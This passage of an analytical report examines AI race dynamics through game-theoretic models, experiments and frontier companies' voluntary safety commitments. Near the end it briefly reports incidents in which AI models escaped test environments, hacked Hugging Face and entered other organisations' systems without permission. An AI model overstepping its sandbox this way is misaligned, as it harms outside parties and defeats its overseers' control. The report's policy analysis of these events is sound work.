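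| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to halting capabilities research because smaller cuts achieve little. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, and quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to about 22 months. If a common rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best one puts 7.7 percent of computing power into research and still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. This is probably the more useful comparison, because a one-year delay is much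 closer to what a government might accept.

The lottery row shows how much of the problem comes from the contest for the prize. Without a reward for speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule brings. But this share depends on which change Gan makes first. If each developer has to count all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize, it requires a V of 2.75 percent and the risk falls to 33 percent. Ending the contest then lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the full improvement. On average over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

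The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

The contest also matters less when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing developers then require a V of 1.7 percent, about seven times as much as under a common rule, which would lower the risk to about 4 percent. Ending the contest achieves 69 percent of the improvement if it comes first and 20 percent if it comes second. The average is 44 percent, so the danger that developers ignore matters slightly more than the contest.

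### When one developer slows down alone

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction if all three adopted that share. Most of the drop comes from the careful developer's own third of the danger, since by Gan's formula the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted.

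Milder restraint has a similar effect. If only one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

When one developer holds back, its rivals may speed up. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe but may also change what it gains from another month's lead. In a nearly equal race among N developers, rivals slow down if the prize is larger than N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers the threshold is three times B, exactly the value Gan uses for the prize, so rivals don't react to a very small act of restraint. It is therefore less certain that others will follow a careful firm than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest.

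A promise by all three developers to follow the common rule would not be stable in this model either. Each would gain by breaking it, because waiting another month is worth far less than the 8.3 percent that would persuade a developer to wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the gain from breaking the promise is calculated rather than invented.

### Why safer methods can speed up the race

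Better safety work lowers the danger but also makes speed more attractive. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But a month of delay then removes less danger, so racing developers raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Gan finds that faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from larger improvements.

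Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If developers must each put 25 percent of their computing power into safety research, up from 5 percent, they put all the rest into capabilities research and leave none for customers. The risk falls to 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety effort. The extra safety work helps a good deal but does not replace a limit on speed.

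Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer would still gain as much by hurrying. It could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, within the limits just described. The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from his assumptions, because he does not model what auditors do. If a bad audit result led a company to postpone an AI model, the accord would affect speed.

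### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, developers would also lose the incentive to race if they all published their capabilities findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would move all the others forward, so that developer would face all the danger its research added. Each developer would then accept another month if V were at least r, exactly as under a common rule.

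Gan's developers share their work, so none of them has a lead to defend. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a different kind of openness, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' work.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A delay of a few months would give the publisher a head start, and keeping some research secret would start the race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own. He keeps the number of developers fixed, though free access to the best methods could bring in newcomers with their own computing power. The result is useful mainly because it shows that secrecy is part of why developers gain from racing, and it only weakly supports publishing the methods behind dangerous models.

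### How much the numbers depend on the scenario

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals published in August 2026. Both are judgments in a worked example. Gan works out how productive safety research is from a third such judgment, that the risk under a government cap is 40 percent.

Gan also assumes the speed of the race. He supposes that racing developers put half their computing power into capabilities research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this their best choice. His model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a fast race, not that competition would lead to one. The required strength is fairly modest, since a developer a full year ahead of two equal rivals would have only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. But nobody has measured κ, and the results depend heavily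 on it. Halving it lowers the research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent, while doubling it raises them to 95 and 81 percent.

Much lower estimates of the danger would change the explanation. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed, because they dislike waiting and ignore most of the danger. At 5 percent, a month at that pace is worth 0.31 percent, still slightly more than the 0.25 percent that a common rule requires. Below about 4 percent, even developers deciding together would have no reason to go slower.

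The common rule is also best only for the developers, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Gan also omits what customers gain from better models, which would justify a faster pace. His model has no revenue from customers either, so a developer free to choose its safety effort would move all the computing power that serves its customers into safety, which no real company would do. Gan therefore fixes the safety share, so his model can't show how far competition reduces safety work. Armstrong and colleagues address that question directly, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

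### Which results survive other assumptions

Adding developers may not always increase the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) reaches a different result from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote a year later. In the 2025 model, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone. A single developer would be fairly cautious. Developers are most reckless when there are two of them, and adding more makes them more careful, provided that none of them values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

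Adding competitors can reduce the risk, because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to decide a contest among many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them however many there are. In one of Polborn's examples, a competitor would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and a lead greatly improves its chance of winning. His formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

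The models differ in what an extra competitor changes. In Polborn's model, a new competitor adds danger of its own only if it is the least careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, adding firms divides a fixed pool of resources among more of them. In Gan's model, a new competitor brings its own computing power, but in the main version it doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. When Gan instead lets each developer add a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race stops rising at three developers. The total risk still grows in every case he calculates, up to five developers, because there are more places where something can go wrong. So going from two developers to one through a merger would reduce the danger in all these models, but going from many to two might not.

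The value of a lead is a more reliable guide to how much risk developers will take than the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues find more danger when skimping on safety puts a developer further ahead, Polborn finds more when a small technical advantage wins a larger share of the prize, and Gan finds more when a month's head start is worth more. A policy that made it easier for customers to switch to a later, safer model could therefore reduce the danger even if the number of developers stayed the same.

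Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. That finding is also likely to hold more widely when several developers could each cause the catastrophe, because the others remain dangerous, but the exact share of 27 percent is much less certain. If only the leading developer poses a danger, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, restraint by a team that was going to lose achieves almost nothing, and restraint by the leader may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

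None of these models allows a developer to slow down for a few months, watch its rivals, and speed up again if they don't follow. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. Real companies can respond to each other, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

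## Can rivals hold back without a government?

Companies A and B release new models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose they face the same prisoner's dilemma with every new model. A joint delay is worth $1 billion to each company, and a company that releases early while the other delays gains $3 billion. A delays until B releases early, and never delays again after that. B can then gain $3 billion once and nothing afterwards, or $1 billion every time. If B doesn't know which decision will be the last, delaying earns it at least as much if it expects three or more decisions, including this one. Neither company needs a court or a regulator to make it delay, because releasing early would lose it the other's cooperation.

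This works only if companies care enough about their future dealings with each other. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off decision, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate. A company that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to care how its rivals will respond.

### How pacing can sustain itself

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, can respond to each other in this way. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, so a firm that slows down while its rival is ahead and still racing makes nobody safer, including itself.

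Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 6 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. If both race, both profits grow by 4 percent a year. Also suppose that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that the firms discount future profits at 8 percent a year.

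If both firms start at the threshold and pace, their profits grow by 2 percent a year and they face no danger. If both race, they gain another 2 points of growth but live with the hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both once the hazard exceeds

(1 − 0.5) × 4% = 2% a year.

The discount rate doesn't affect this cutoff when the hazard is constant, because it applies equally to both paths.

This is a joint comparison, between both firms pacing and both firms racing. It does not settle what each firm would do by itself. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. With a constant hazard there are two cutoffs:

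- **Pacing** can be an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2 percent here.
- **Racing** can be an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, which is 3 percent here.

The letter g stands for the speed of safety progress (0.5), α for the growth a firm gets from its own development (6 percent), and β for the loss it suffers from its rival's development (2 percent). The table shows each path's value as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit.

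| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | What can sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 2.5% | 15.4 | 16.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% | 12.5 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

Below 2 percent, pacing can't last, because either firm can race from a tie and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. The racing firm's own capability determines the hazard, just as it would in a joint race, and its rival can never get ahead of it.

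Racing is no longer stable when the hazard is above 3 percent. Consider a firm at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up 3 percent a year in profit growth (half of its own 6 percent) but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Pacing is worthwhile when the hazard exceeds 3 percent, even if the rival never slows down.

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival will do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the firm paces until the rival catches up, it gets 1.5 percent less than if it races at once, because it gains a short safe period but loses its lead. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

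Some chief executives describe their position much this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both in *Racing to Ruin*. The statements are weak evidence, because a company that intends to race loses little by saying it would prefer to pause.

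### Starting too late

The pacing strategy also covers firms that are not at the threshold. Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. A firm that has gone too far can therefore return to pacing without starting a permanent race.

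But even a high hazard doesn't make firms wait if they are far above the threshold, with capabilities far ahead of safety. In the worked example, with a hazard of 2.5 percent, two equal firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.9 years. With a hazard of 4 percent, they would wait up to 5.8 years. If safety needs longer than that, both keep racing, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and still face the hazard in the meantime.

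Firms may also start to hold back only when the danger is already far too high for everyone else. In the example, they prefer to race until the hazard reaches 2 percent a year, which adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster over a decade. They count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to society.

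Better safety work can help or hurt, depending on what it changes. If it makes the safety threshold rise at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 1.5 percent, so pacing becomes easier to sustain. But if it leaves the threshold unchanged and lowers the hazard above it from 4 percent to 1 percent, two firms that would have paced safely now race, with a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in ten years.

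Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this response risk compensation. They study states that must decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making the most powerful version somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states that would otherwise have chosen a weaker, safer version switch to it. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Gan's developers also sped up when safety research improved, but the extra speed cancelled only part of the benefit.

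In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms also agree on the size of the hazard. If A put it at 4 percent and B put it at 1 percent, B would expect to do better by racing, whatever A did. If A slowed down, B would soon take the lead and raise the hazard for both. Evidence that persuades both firms may therefore matter as much as a promise between them.

### A lead that nobody can see

A threat to respond works only if companies can see what they are responding to. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a burst of progress months after it happened. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version of their analysis where a model becomes visible, and creates profit and danger, only when the firm deploys it after a fixed lag.

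Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed, and a firm takes six months to notice that its rival is racing. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Once the rival notices, it races too, but it can't undo the lead, so the cheater's profits stay higher until a disaster strikes.

In the worked example, the lag affects whether pacing can last only when the hazard is between 2 and 3 percent. Below that range pacing cannot last, and above it pacing can last, whatever the lag. Within the range, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, the longest workable lag is about 11 years by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, far longer than any company is likely to keep a model secret.

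The longest lag is much shorter if rivalry is fiercer. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profit by 20 percent a year and its rival's development lowers it by 16 percent. Joint growth is still 4 percent, so pacing is as attractive to the pair as before. But the limit on the lag falls to about a year at a hazard of 2.5 percent, and to two and a half months at 2.1 percent. Hidden progress therefore matters most when companies can take a lot of business from each other and pacing is only slightly better than racing.

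Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. If internal AI systems are dangerous before deployment, earlier information would have another benefit, which this version of Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out.

### When information makes a race worse

As the earlier race models showed, finding out how able a rival is can calm a lopsided race or inflame a close one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where two states each choose a level of safety once, the balance depends on how much a lead in performance counts. If state 1 performs at k₁ and state 2 at k₂, state 1 wins with probability

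e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this model, m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, chance alone decides the race, and as m grows, even the slightest lead becomes enough to win. In one calculation for bitter rivals, public knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. At that level, a state that dropped half its precautions in an otherwise equal race would win 95 percent of the time.

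Two Cold War cases suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own delayed programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

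The main difference from the pacing model is that a firm that chooses only once can use what it knows about a rival to decide whether cutting corners is worthwhile, but not to reward or punish the rival later. When firms choose repeatedly, one that speeds up has to expect its rivals to respond. Openness is therefore more likely to help while companies still have time to change course, and more likely to hurt in a final sprint where a small lead decides the outcome.

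Even in a longer race, how a rival's position affects the danger depends on how hostile the competitors are. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states gain knowledge over time, and a state that is behind may catch up. A moderately hostile state tends to wait while it is behind, so the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile state that is not too far behind may gamble on an unsafe version because it sees no other way to win, so the danger falls if it catches up.

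One way to discourage such a gamble is to give the lagging state something to lose. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which that state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to the pact out of self-interest, so no higher authority has to enforce it.

### Waiting for the other to stop

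Information about a rival's conduct can also backfire. In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and they can't restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would stop once its rival had, because each knows that its rival will follow. Competition can still push them further than a monopolist would go. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two rivals could go as far as 3.5.

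If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped racing, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground long before its rival responds. If they learn faster, and each knows the other is rational, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, but neither then gains much by waiting.

Holding back is harder if each firm fears that its rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's extreme example, a continuing race would bring disaster within a year on average, if the model's unit of time is read as a year. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, racing forever is the only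 equilibrium. If news arrives faster than that, a firm has reason to stop first, and cooperation returns.

Moderately fast news about whether a rival has stopped does harm here because a firm loses little by waiting for it. The firm can carry on briefly past the agreed time and check whether its rival has really stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement, though the exact range where this holds depends on invented numbers and on the assumption that nobody can restart.

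### Making cooperation less risky

Askell and colleagues describe the same problem with a simpler calculation. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperation. A should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is A's payoff if both cooperate, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. A higher a, a higher b and a lower c are the three conditions for cooperation already described. The formula adds two more: A has more reason to cooperate if it trusts B more (a higher p), and if the outcome is worse when neither cooperates (a lower d).

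In the assurance game described earlier, A needed to be 75 percent confident that B would delay. If the outcome where both release early became $1 billion worse for each company, A would need to be only 67 percent confident. The conditions also reinforce each other. If B learns that A has more to gain from cooperating, B has more reason to trust A, which gives A more reason to trust B. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend some forgiveness, so that one mistake or misunderstanding doesn't end cooperation.

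Proposals for helping rival companies cooperate include correcting mistaken beliefs about each other, working together on shared research problems, opening more AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. Shared research could raise the value of cooperation and give companies regular contact, while oversight could show whether a rival is keeping its word. Companies can start much of this themselves. But companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and an unclear agreement leaves room for honest disagreement about whether anyone has broken it.

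Experience from other industries suggests that self-regulation works better when backed by a regulator. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Two industries are too few to settle the point, and nuclear operators, unlike AI developers, rarely compete to be first with a new technology.

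### How people play an AI race

The models assume that firms calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The players could see each other's past choices and progress.

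Unsafe development also earned more points. If both players were safe, each earned 1 point, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe rival earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which were split if the players were tied. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

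But a player who finished first or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose unsafe development. The researchers later added the 10 percent group. Unsafe play looked more common in that group, but the difference was not significant in their analysis of play after the first round.

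The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions was that participants responded to their rival. When both players were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of the participant making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. When a participant had just played unsafe while the rival played safe, the estimate was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Falling behind may encourage risk-taking, but the experiment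 better supports the idea that people copy a rival's unsafe choices.

Even that pattern is a correlation found after the planned tests had failed. Players who watch each other for several rounds influence each other throughout, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of a single unsafe choice. A new experiment could isolate it by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

Fernández Domingos and Han also asked which simple strategies would spread if players imitated successful ones. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start safe and then copy the rival. Much as in the pacing model, greater danger favoured conditional restraint. But the version that best fitted the participants' choices contained so much random behaviour that success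 had little influence on which strategies spread, so it is weak evidence that people reasoned this way.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, repeats the game with seven language models as players and adds races among three to five of them. The researchers first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs.

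Some models also chose differently when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed the labels for the two actions, although the game was the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore treats its results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts tested.

Language models with similar overall rates of unsafe play often reacted differently to a rival's choices and to being ahead or behind. Unsafe play also didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors. These results neither confirm nor refute the economic models in which more developers mean more danger, because a language model that can't keep track of the race isn't responding to its real incentives. They are more useful as a warning against using language models to predict how companies will behave.

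### Strategy games with people in the room

Longer games let players talk, bargain and deceive. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu while AI advances over several years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about patterns they had noticed.

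The facilitators reported that technology companies generally ended up racing. Players often stressed safety to governments but gave it less priority inside their own companies. Cooperation was hard and usually came about when a government partnered with companies or nationalised them. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

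This is the most direct evidence here against restraint without a government. But the designers built the game around a race to advanced AI and partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced and that racing often ended badly. The facilitators' impressions also can't show how often players would have cooperated under different rules. The reports of deception are more informative, because the game allowed agreements and players still found reasons to cheat on them.

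### From small stakes to large companies

An experiment with small stakes can show that a mechanism is possible. In the online experiment, ordinary people chose unsafe development even when they could lose everything they had earned in the game, and their appetite for risk didn't explain it. So a race can become dangerous without unusually reckless leaders. Participants also appeared to respond to their rivals, which is a reason to take seriously the threats and promises that the pacing model depends on.

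The size of an effect in a nine-round game can't show how much risk a frontier developer would take. A chief executive may lose billions of dollars or a career, has months to think, and answers to a board, investors and employees. Companies can also hire lawyers, talk to their rivals and build a reputation over many years. Some of these differences favour caution, and others, such as pressure from investors to keep up, favour speed.

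The experiment also leaves out the risk of a disaster that hurts both companies. A player who acted unsafely risked only their own winnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives each a reason to make sure the other doesn't have to race. Players in the experiment had no such reason, so it may underestimate how willing companies would be to hold back together.

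Small-stakes games are better suited to comparing rules. Every participant in the online experiment could see what the rival had just done, so the results don't show whether that visibility made play safer. Researchers could run the same game with a disaster that hits every player, and vary how long players wait to see each other's moves. That would test the prediction that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

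## What have the companies' own promises achieved?

Since 2023, frontier developers have made safety promises that no law required. Billions of dollars depend on how they keep these promises, so their record is a more direct test of restraint than a game played for small stakes. But a promise is weak evidence of restraint if the company would have done the same thing anyway, and it can't reassure rivals who can't check whether the company is keeping it.

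### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reporting what the models could and couldn't do, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

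The companies gave up fairly little by making these promises. A company already has good reasons to test its product and to stop thieves from copying a model that was expensive to train. None of the eight commitments limited how capable a model could be or how soon a company could release it.

Even so, compliance was hard to establish. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's security was poor. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a low-scoring company had weak defences or just hadn't disclosed them.

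At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The promise could have been much more expensive, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken its promise by continuing.

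Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that keeps an expensive promise alone may lose ground to less careful competitors, so some safety policies include exceptions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective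 than the other developer.

This makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model already helps criminals with an attack, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrollable model is a separate danger, however careless OpenAI's rivals are.

A promise to stay safer than the least careful developer can also allow a large drop in safety. If OpenAI's filters stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50 percent, OpenAI could go down to 60 percent and still be more protective. The only other limit would be its own judgement of whether the overall risk had risen. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had announced a change, but they would find it hard to check that judgement or whether its filters were still better than the rival's.

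Anthropic originally made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The policy led Anthropic to add stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic had not announced any pause in training under the policy when it withdrew the pledge in February 2026.

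The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. These promises are easier to check than the old pledge, but they demand much less of the company than a pause would. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. The company also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

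Anthropic's argument is strongest if only the leading developer is dangerous. It is weaker if every developer adds its own danger, as in Gan's scenario, where one developer's restraint still achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

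Kaplan was also among the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, as were Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together.

The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, so the statement required almost nothing of their employers. It could still be useful if the companies face an assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement made it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

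The request became more urgent that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI then discovered it had been training models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. A company may therefore break its safety promises without knowing it, even if it wants to keep them.

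OpenAI may also have had some warning. The *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Other companies had less serious incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

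These disclosures show that companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts about themselves. They can't show how many incidents companies missed or kept private.

The government's response that August was also hard to check. It met the leading developers at the White House and produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it did not publish the text, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A month later, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask President Trump to release it. Without the text, outsiders could not know what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

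### Amodei's three steps

Amodei took the Hugging Face incident as a warning to the whole industry. Little harm came of it, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. In September he proposed a plan with three steps:

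- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because competition law may stand in the way.
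- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, the one part of the plan that does not require it to slow down. The company has to share secrets and risk outsiders finding something embarrassing, which is a real but modest burden. Embedded evaluators are useful mainly because they can check whether a company keeps its other promises. An evaluator who can see how a company uses its computers could confirm that it had postponed a training run, which a rival or a journalist could not.

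How much the public learns still depends on the company, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. But outside assessors can correct a company's own account. In November, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated how much AI research had accelerated.

The analyst Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that other chief executives agreed with Amodei within hours, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The executives who agreed did not commit to anything specific, so their agreement is evidence just as weak as the remarks Hassabis and Amodei made in January about a pause.

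### The White House Accord

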